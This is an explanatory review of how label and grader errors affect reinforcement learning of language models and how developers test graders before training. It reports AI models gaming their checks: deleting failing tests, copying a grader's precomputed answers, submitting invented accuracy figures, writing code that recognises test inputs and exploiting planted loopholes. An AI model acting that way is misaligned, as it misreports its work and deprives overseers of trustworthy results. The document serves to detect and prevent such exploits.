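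A wrong key rewards one mistake and fails every other answer, including the right one, whereas flipping a question rewards every wrong answer equally, so no particular mistake gains on the others. With a wrong key, the false-negative rate on the question is 1, so J is 0 minus the share of wrong rollouts that match the key. According to the abstract of *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, a label influences training only if the policy can produce rollouts that match it. Here the keys were the model's own mistakes, so it matched them easily. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones.

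On each question with one of these wrong keys, the model could earn the reward by repeating its usual mistake, and the high rewards suggest that it often did. Gupta and Joshi list these keys among the errors that a policy cannot exploit, which is true in the sense that no single trick works on every question.

Random answer keys did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang used arbitrary whole numbers as answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The model would seldom match such a key, so the rule about matching labels does not readily explain the fall. Perhaps a lucky match was often the only success in its group of 16, which gave it a large advantage and reinforced guessing.

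The kind of error explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies. The measured losses on MATH-500 are close at similar error rates: flipping the labels on 40% of questions lowered the score by 3.8 points, and using wrong answer keys for 50% lowered it by about 3. The studies differ more in what they compare these losses with. Lv and colleagues use the 70-point gain over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang use what a model learns without any check of correctness. The second comparison is more useful for a developer who wants to know what accurate labels are worth. The kind of error matters most at high rates. Flipping half the labels leaves the model nothing to learn from, whereas a model trained entirely on wrong keys still learns to present its answers properly.

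Ordinary human mistakes can do just as much damage. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They corrected the errors by hand and trained five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version. The models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher on a test set that had also been corrected.

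### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can undo their average effect without finding a single wrong label. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give two ways of doing it. Their backward correction replaces each observed reward with

(observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

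For the grader with 15% false positives and 25% false negatives, J is 0.6, so a pass becomes 0.85/0.6 = 1.42 and a failure becomes −0.15/0.6 = −0.25. A good repair then earns 0.75 × 1.42 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 1 on average, and a failed one earns 0.15 × 1.42 − 0.85 × 0.25 = 0, as they would with a perfect grader. Dividing by J also makes random swings in the reward larger, and at J = 0.1 it makes every error ten times as large.

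The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. A rollout that the grader accepts gets a weight equal to that rate, here +0.25, and one that it rejects gets the rate minus 1, here −0.75. Good repairs then get an average weight of 0 and failed repairs an average of −0.6, so the average update points the same way as with a perfect grader. To estimate the rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a small judging model and count how many it accepts. Both corrections must come after GRPO standardizes the rewards, because standardization cancels any fixed rescaling done before it.

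Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. With real graders, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The same experiments showed that uncorrected noise can harm abilities outside the training task. One small Llama model trained on mathematics fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-C, a set of school science questions.

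The forward correction failed on wrong answer keys. Even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rates, it did no better than ordinary GRPO. Neither did the four other GRPO variants they tested, which were designed for stability and not specifically for wrong labels. A correction based on average rates treats every pass alike, so it does not distinguish a pass for the right answer from a pass for the favoured mistake. For the same reason, it would not help with deleted tests. The coding agent's 160 deletions give a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, so the correction leaves the reward for a deletion almost exactly at 1.

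### Planting errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues compared kinds of error directly by planting them in the grader for a task with exact answers. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps, with four rollouts on each of 64 new problems per step. The models learned from the faulty grader, while the researchers tracked their real accuracy with a perfect one.

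| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| passes anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
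| passes anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen3-1.7B's scores by at most 3.4 points and OLMo3-7B's by up to 13.5 points, which Egashira and colleagues describe as delayed training. Systematic false negatives also did little harm to either model, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the grader failed every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to add repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic. However, a policy cannot avoid false negatives that cover a whole subject, so it learns nothing in that subject.

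Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every rollout was earning a reward of 1 by about step 50, so learning stopped while many answers were still slightly wrong. The same happened when the grader rewarded the word "Certainly". The model began otherwise sensible solutions with the word, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

In the "python" case, the model learned not only to use the word but also to write what looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up output. Because it couldn't run the program, the number it gave was nearly always wrong, but the grader rewarded it anyway. Accuracy fell from 20.6% before training to 0.6%, while the same model reached 85.6% when trained with a perfect grader.

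To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all rollouts y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage the rollout would have with a perfect grader. The conditional advantage is positive if rollouts with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right, so right ones have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If a phrase occurs in four rollouts and three of them are right, its conditional advantage is (3 × 1.73 − 0.58)/4 = 1.15. If all four are wrong, it is −0.58.

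The researchers tested this measure on OLMo3-7B with about 60 three-word phrases, each found in 5 to 15% of the model's answers before training. They trained a separate model for each phrase, using a grader that passed any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
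| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without solving anything. Phrases with a positive advantage led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare, because they spread along with correct solutions. Rare phrases with a negative advantage mostly disappeared.

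The growth equations alone do not predict that last result, since every answer with "let me verify" earned a 1. Honest accuracy probably rose fast enough to close most of the reward gap before the phrase could spread. Another test fits this explanation. When the grader passed "python" answers only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally, because answering honestly earns more than the trick once the policy solves over half the problems. When the grader passed them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

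The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, but it comes from one arithmetic task with artificial errors. Ordinary judging models have also led to similar failures. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

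In the arithmetic task, using a perfect grader on every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Why a low error rate did not predict safety

An error rate measured before training covers only the starting policy's answers, and training changes those answers. In the arithmetic task, the false-positive rate for near misses rose to almost 100% even though the grader did not change. The rate can also stay at zero if the policy never produces the trigger. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word, so it learned as if the grader were perfect.

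Making a grader stricter did not always make it safer. The researchers started with a grader that accepted wrong answers within a range on both sides of the true value, then removed one side of the range. The grader initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. A two-sided range rewards overestimates and underestimates equally, so it favours neither, but the one-sided range apparently pushed the model towards errors in one direction.

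J has the same weakness. Suppose the coding agent repairs 20% of bugs when it tries, and the grader's only mistake is passing test deletions. At first J is 0.999. If deletions spread to half of all rollouts, the false-positive rate rises to 56%, but J is still 0.44. So J can stay well above zero while deletions become common. J compares the average right rollout with the average wrong one, and the theory assumes that the policy can choose a right answer as easily as a wrong one. A real agent can delete a test far more reliably than it can repair a difficult bug.

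Some systematic errors stay harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang (2026) with programming tests that covered too little. The tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. In the arithmetic task, a grader that passed any answer of a certain length usually only slowed training, because the policy had trouble producing answers of that length. It did more damage when the length was close to what normal training produces.

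### The dispute over random rewards

Random rewards have a J of 0 and should produce only drift, as they did when Lv and colleagues flipped half their questions. A result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) seems to contradict the whole analysis. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and according to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains were mostly absent in Llama and OLMo2 models, and they largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

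Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a probability. In their account, clipping favours what the model already does often, and this model often reasons in a style resembling code, which suits mathematics. Random rewards would then strengthen a useful habit without teaching the model anything new.

Wu and colleagues reply in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had probably seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. If a model has memorized the answers, training may raise its score just by making it more likely to recall them. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the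 gains. They report gains in some models outside the Qwen family and attribute them to the strength of the starting model.

These studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models, so the cause remains open. Shao and colleagues also claimed in the same work that training on entirely wrong answer keys came within 5% of training on correct ones. The relabelling by Zhu and Kang bears on this separate claim, where the problem was right answers among the supposedly wrong keys, not test problems in the model's earlier training data. Neither claim shows that label quality is unimportant. To measure what labels contribute, a developer can compare them with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, using problems newer than the model.

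### Noise in human preference data

Errors in human comparisons first affect the reward model trained on them. Suppose raters pick the wrong response at random in 20% of comparisons. If careful raters would prefer response A 90% of the time, the recorded preference for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which still favors A but by a smaller margin. For any error rate e below 50%, random errors multiply the margin by 1 − 2e, which equals J when both kinds of mistake are equally common. With enough comparisons, a reward model can still learn the right order.

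Lv and colleagues tested reward models on HelpSteer3, a collection of about 40,000 open-ended requests, each with two responses that people had rated. They stopped a reward model's training at different points to get versions that agreed with the human ratings 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, then used each version to train a separate copy of Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o compared the resulting models on 200 requests, and human evaluators broadly agreed with its judgments. The model trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 75% version by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% version by a net 25%.

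The weakest reward model also gave scores that were bunched close together, so its errors may not be the only reason for the result. A learned reward model's errors are also systematic. It gives the same text the same score every time, so the policy can learn what raises that score. A 75% agreement rate therefore protects against exploitable errors no better than a low false-positive rate does.

A deliberately inaccurate bonus improved the results in this experiment. Whenever a reward model gave a low score, Lv and colleagues added a small reward for phrases typical of careful reasoning, whether or not that score was deserved. This cut the 65% version's deficit against the 85% version from 25% to 8%. They had no comparable remedy for scores that were too high, because a large deduction for missing phrases could have led the model back to endless reasoning.

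Systematic mistakes by raters are harder to average out. For example, showing raters more clips of the robot gripper from the same camera angle would only have taught the reward model their mistake more reliably. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied preference errors that depend on features of the behaviour being compared. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these errors substantially weakened a leading method for handling noisy preferences in some settings, and a method with no explicit protection against noise often did better.

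## Testing automated graders before training

A developer who finds a grader's faults before training can repair them without also having to undo what a policy has learned from them. The work has six steps:

1. State what the task is for and what must not happen.
2. List what the grader checks and what it does not.
3. Measure both of its error rates on the model's own rollouts.
4. Search for wrong work that it passes.
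5. Remove or repair tasks that nobody can solve honestly.
6. Repeat the tests as the model improves.

### Purpose and blind spots

The coding agent must fix the bug without altering the tests, copying a ready-made fix or writing code that recognizes the test inputs. Its grader checks only whether the remaining tests pass. Comparing the prohibitions with what the grader checks shows, before the agent makes any attempts, that it could delete a failing test and still pass the grader.

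The list should also cover what the agent can read. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, o3 found a folder with the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never opened the model file, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

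### Typical errors of rules, tests and judging models

Rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a study of mathematics checkers by Huang and colleagues, at least 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right. But the rules accepted only 86 to 93% of right answers on average, and 35 to 58% on general science questions. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on a checker's settings. Xin rewrote answer keys in mathematically identical ways and found that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, an error that a policy could learn to exploit.

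Test suites tend to err by passing programs that fail on cases the tests don't cover. When Liu and colleagues expanded the tests of the HumanEval benchmark 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%. Larger suites can also reject correct programs. Zhang found that the original tests of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those accepted programs were wrong.

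Judging models often accept empty or formulaic responses. Zhao and colleagues gave them single symbols and stock openings in place of answers. Llama-3-70B approved these 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Newer judges may do better, but developers would have to test them to know.

Gupta and Joshi also collected cases in which researchers measured both error rates for the same grader. A rubric here is a list of criteria that the judge applies to each answer.

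| Grader | Material | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer-matching rule | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| judging model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| weak judge with a rubric | medical questions | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| weak judge with a rubric | science questions | 19.8% | 4.4% |

AceMath-7B-RM is a learned model, yet it errs mostly by rejecting, so the kind of grader is only a rough guide to its faults.

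All of these rates come from fixed sets of answers, but a developer needs the rates for the model about to be trained. The developer can estimate them by sampling separately from the rollouts the grader passed and those it failed, then checking both samples more carefully. In Zhang's study, 16 programs per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those wrong rewards.

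A small random sample will probably miss a rare action. A developer who reads 200 randomly chosen rollouts from the coding agent has an 18% chance of seeing one where the agent deleted a test, and would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

### Searching for wrong work that passes

A quicker way to test a grader is to create wrong responses on purpose. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs. The developer starts from tasks with known answers and generates responses that are wrong in particular ways, such as giving two contradictory answers or printing the expected text without computing it. An ordinary grader and a stricter one then score every response. When the ordinary grader accepts a response that the stricter one rejects, the developer adds a check and tries again with new variations.

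Ray tested this on small graders with deliberate bugs, so their initial error rates can't be used to estimate those of graders in use, but the effect of each repair is informative. A code grader that counted printed text as a result accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 after Ray made it require real return values, and none after he added hidden tests. A mathematics grader that took the first number in a response as the answer accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers, and requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. The grader still accepted all 28 after Ray added a check for contradictory answers, but rejected them once he tightened the numerical tolerance.

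A stricter grader can seem more accurate than it is. Ray ran an existing checker for structured tool calls on 80 wrong calls. It accepted none, but only because it could not parse any of them. Test material should therefore include good work in unusual formats, and the developer should count parsing failures separately from rejections.

Wrong fixes that pass the tests are harder to write by formula for a real software project, so Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write them. The tasks were 49 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source Python projects. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the official fix, and asked it for changes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing change alongside the official fix on 6 to 12 further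 inputs. On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), a change passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. One such change skipped the fix only when it detected that either of two particular test functions was calling it.

A patch that behaves differently from the official fix is not always wrong, since a bug can have several valid repairs. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the share to 8.2%. The comparison with the official fix is still essential, because when Rajan hid that fix from a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the attacker's passing "exploits" were the official fix itself.

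Attacking agents look for shortcuts and may overlook a grader that is too tolerant. Rajan damaged the correct outputs for a set of scientific tasks by scaling them, shuffling rows or blanking values. Of 40 graders, 5 accepted clearly wrong results, including one that gave full reward when the required locations were all "not a number". An attacking agent had finished its attempt on four of these five graders and found no way past any of them.

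### Faulty tasks in benchmarks and training data

Some tests reject every honest solution, so in training they can reward only tricks. OpenAI's two audits in 2026 suggest that faulty tests are common. The audits covered only benchmarks, which measure finished models, and not training sets. But training tasks often come from the same source as benchmark tasks, which is past changes to open-source projects. R2E-Gym, a set of coding tasks for reinforcement learning, is one example.

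In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave contamination as a reason to stop using the benchmark, meaning that models had probably seen its tasks in training. Rajan cites the accompanying audit, which found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit concentrated on hard tasks, so that percentage may not hold for the whole benchmark.

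OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so some of those may be broken too.

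Many of the faults penalize honest work. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, and some descriptions leave out a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests cover too little, so incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

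Rajan's study offers more direct evidence about training. It re-examined 873 rollouts from a public collection that earlier researchers had used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Those researchers had kept each rollout because it passed its tests. In 19.4% of the rollouts, the repair behaved differently from the official fix on a case that the bug report describes, and a judging model classified 6.9% of the 873 repairs as wrong. The share judged wrong was 5.4% for rollouts from R2E-Gym and 2.3% for a newer collection. No person checked these judgments, and with a second judging model, the 6.9% would have been as high as 10.5%. One of the wrong repairs detected the test's random numbers and returned the answers from a table included in its code.

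Repairing a faulty test suite can replace one error with another. Of 105 extra tests that a language model wrote to block known exploits, 65 rejected the official fix. Another model judged whether such tests blocked the exploits. Rajan could check 61 of its verdicts that a test did, and only 31 were right. An early version of the study relied on those verdicts and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired. In the later check, the judge counted 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1.

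A safer rule is to keep a new test only if the official fix passes it and the exploit fails it. Rajan produced tests that met this rule for 290 of 324 wrong repairs. If the developer can't write such a test, they can drop the task.

### Impossible tasks

A loophole affects training only if the policy uses it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily models exploit loopholes. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. In one version they changed a single expected result, such as from 4 to 5. In another they kept the original check and added a second one that requires a different result for the same input. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty test, so every pass is a violation. To confirm that the tasks were impossible, they ran the official solution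 and an empty one on each SWE-bench task and discarded any task that either passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the 349 SWE-bench tasks that had one altered result, but only 2.9% of 103 shorter programming problems altered in the same way. When the tests contradicted each other, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything.

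Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero but also lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped models from editing the tests, but did not stop them from writing code that recognized particular test inputs. Letting models stop and ask for human help reduced cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Models used to check the transcripts for cheating caught 86 to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench.

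The rate measures how often the policy tries a trick when honest work cannot succeed. A developer about to train can use it to estimate what broken tasks will reinforce. It is less informative about ordinary tasks, where the same model may not need the trick.

### Planted loopholes

Another approach is to leave a known loophole in a task that does have an honest solution. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle. In some games it contained a file with the solution, and in others it exposed a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, files let a model read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The program recorded any use of these loopholes, so the results did not depend on a judging model.

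Across 12 models, the average rate of use was 34.8% for the bugs, 12.7% for the solution file and 3.8% for inserting text. A model's use of one loophole was a poor predictor of its use of another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of sessions, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% and the solution file in 10%. A developer would therefore want to plant several kinds of loophole. Explicitly forbidding the use of loopholes reduced it but did not eliminate it.

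The count includes accidents, such as a model opening the solution file while exploring, but training would reinforce those too.

### Restated tasks

Some shortcuts involve no forbidden file access that a check could detect, but they fail when the task changes in a way that should not matter. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The grader checked only whether the rule gave each train the right direction, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

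To detect answers that listed names instead of stating a rule, the researchers renamed the trains and cars, left their colours and other properties alone, and checked whether the same answer still worked, as a real rule would. GPT-5-nano had passed 184 of the 250 hardest tasks with such a shortcut, and the much stronger GPT-5 had passed one this way. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 in 1,000 tasks at its highest.

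Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to reinforcement learning with automatic graders, because none of the models without such training used a shortcut. For closed models, they had to assume how the developer had trained them. The training does not always produce shortcuts, since two of the three OLMo models that had it used none. Firmer evidence comes from an experiment in which the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original grader and one with a grader that renamed the trains first. With the original grader, the reward began to diverge from real performance around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With renaming, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a good diagnostic test can also serve as the grader.

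### Hardening the environment

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark measures how often models take shortcuts in longer tasks that involve tools and can all be solved honestly. Among 13 models, the share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training. After that initial training, the developers trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also wasn't trained on V3's example responses.

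The harder versions of the tasks had the same loopholes but took more work to solve honestly. The measured cheating rate rose for every model, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase, from 0% to 1.8%, could be chance. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. The two results are compatible because extra difficulty makes a shortcut more attractive when honest work could succeed, which it can't on an impossible task. Simpler projects may also be easier to cheat in.

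Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the files used for grading, verifying intermediate steps and rejecting malformed output. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The test used finished models, whereas a policy in training would have thousands of steps in which to find the remaining exploits. Still, the result suggests that simple engineering prevents most of the exploits that current models use.

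For the coding agent, any of these checks would have caught the deleted test:

- Before training, submit an attempt that only deletes the failing test. If it receives a 1, the grader has a false positive.
- Give the agent some tasks with impossible tests and inspect any that it passes.
- Record a digital fingerprint of every test file at the start and compare it at the end.
- Restore the original test files before grading.
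- Require each test that failed at the start to run and pass, identified by name.
- Run further tests from a location that the agent cannot read or change.

These safeguards protect against different things. Restoring the tests takes away the reward for deleting a failing one, but an agent that repairs the bug and also deletes a slow test still gets a 1. The fingerprints reveal both deletions. Checking by name catches a missing test but not one that the agent has emptied so that it always passes. The hidden tests are needed because none of the file checks stops an agent from writing code that recognizes the visible test inputs. If a task requires changes to a test, a changed fingerprint should lead to a review instead of an automatic 0.

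### What tests before training cannot predict

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicts the outcome of training. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Yan and colleagues in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than at the start, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The checker xVerify classified answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it as the reward raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models but trained better policies.

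A more accurate judge also cannot fix a wrong rubric. If the rubric for the coding agent requires only that all tests pass and the change is small, a perfect judge will give the deletion full marks. Gupta and Joshi report that Mahmoud and colleagues observed this kind of problem in training on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge prevented that growth, but when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. To find such a fault, a developer has to check high-scoring answers against the purpose of the task rather than the rubric.

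Training a judge to resist known tricks helps, but new tricks can still fool it. Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that made a judge approve wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Across ten policy training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses seen with the original ones. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

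The results also go out of date as models improve. Zhou and colleagues tested a judge that had no answer key, and it caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In Rajan's attack on SWE-bench Verified, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the share of tasks found exploitable from 22.4% to 57.8%, although the tests had not changed. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the original 731 tasks, but the benchmark still accepted a wrong solution on 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled. The attacker in these tests should therefore be at least as capable as the policy is likely to become during training.

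## Measuring the accuracy of human labels

Developers often judge an automated grader by how well it matches people, and they train reward models directly on people's choices. Mistakes in the human labels therefore affect both the grader's evaluation and the reward model. A developer can estimate how common these mistakes are by comparing labellers with each other or with experts, and by mixing in items with known answers.

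### Agreement between labellers

The simplest check is to give two people the same comparison and see how often they agree. If one response really is better, and each labeller independently picks the wrong one with probability e, they agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

An error rate of 10% gives 82% agreement, 20% gives 68%, and guessing gives 50%. Because guessing already produces some agreement, statisticians often report kappa instead, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement:

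kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported early measurements in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Labellers hired through Scale AI picked the happiest of four story continuations or the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. Five different labellers answered each query in a 5% subset, and two of the researchers labelled a sample of that subset.

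| Who is compared | Story agreement | Kappa | Summary agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two labellers | 38% | 0.17 | 46% | 0.28 |
| a researcher and a labeller | 44% | 0.25 | 38% | 0.17 |
| two researchers | 62% | 0.49 | 61% | 0.48 |

Figures from 2019 are weak evidence about labelling today, but the pattern is still useful. Even the researchers who designed the task agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. When each text has a different flaw, people have to decide which flaw matters most, and there may be no right answer.

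On summaries, the labellers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The margins of error are wide, but the difference is consistent with the labellers sharing a standard that the researchers did not. The trained model's behaviour also suggests a shared standard. It mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers simply checked for copying because it was quick. Agreement statistics do not reveal such a shortcut, because labellers who use it agree with each other.

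The form of the question also affects the accuracy of labels. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality filter with a simple strategy. For ambiguous tasks, the researchers suggest asking labellers to describe a problem or provide a correction, because two people who disagree about the worst flaw in a summary may still agree that both flaws are real.

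### Hidden items and expert review

Agreement between labellers does not show who is right, so developers also hide items with known answers among the ordinary work. Scale AI first had a small group of trusted labellers judge many comparisons. It used the ones on which several of them agreed as test items, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

Judging one labeller's accuracy takes a fair number of items. A labeller who errs 10% of the time gets 5 of 50 items wrong on average, but anything from 2 to 9 is normal, and a labeller who errs 20% of the time will often fall in that range too. With 200 items, the two would get about 20 and 40 wrong, a difference that is much easier to detect.

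Test items chosen because trusted labellers agreed on them are probably easier than the rest, and their labels reflect any misconception those labellers share. Labellers can also learn to recognize test items. Scale's came from the untrained model, so they stood out more as training changed the model's writing, and a labeller could have worked carefully only on those items.

Hidden items also measure only the mistakes that they give labellers a chance to make. If the coding agent deletes a test in 1 rollout in 1,000, never noticing deletions raises a labeller's overall error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. To measure how often labellers miss deletions, the developer has to plant rollouts that contain them. About 100 planted rollouts are enough to estimate the miss rate to within 10 percentage points.

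Developers can also have an expert settle disagreements between labellers, which is called adjudication. If two labellers each err independently on 10% of comparisons, they disagree on 18%, and the expert reviews only those. Both are wrong on another 1%, which the expert never sees. Developers can estimate how often both labellers are wrong by sending the expert a random sample of the comparisons on which they agreed.

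### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Another option is to collect several labels for each comparison and take the majority. With three labellers who err independently with probability e, the majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

majority error = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 10%, this is 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%. Five labellers would bring it down to 0.9%.

The formula assumes that every comparison is equally hard. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the item. Suppose labellers err on 2% of easy comparisons and 42% of hard ones, and a fifth of the comparisons are hard. The average error is still 10%, but the majority of three is wrong 7.7% of the time, compared with 2.8% if all comparisons were equally hard. On any comparison that most people get wrong, adding labellers makes the majority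 more likely to be wrong.

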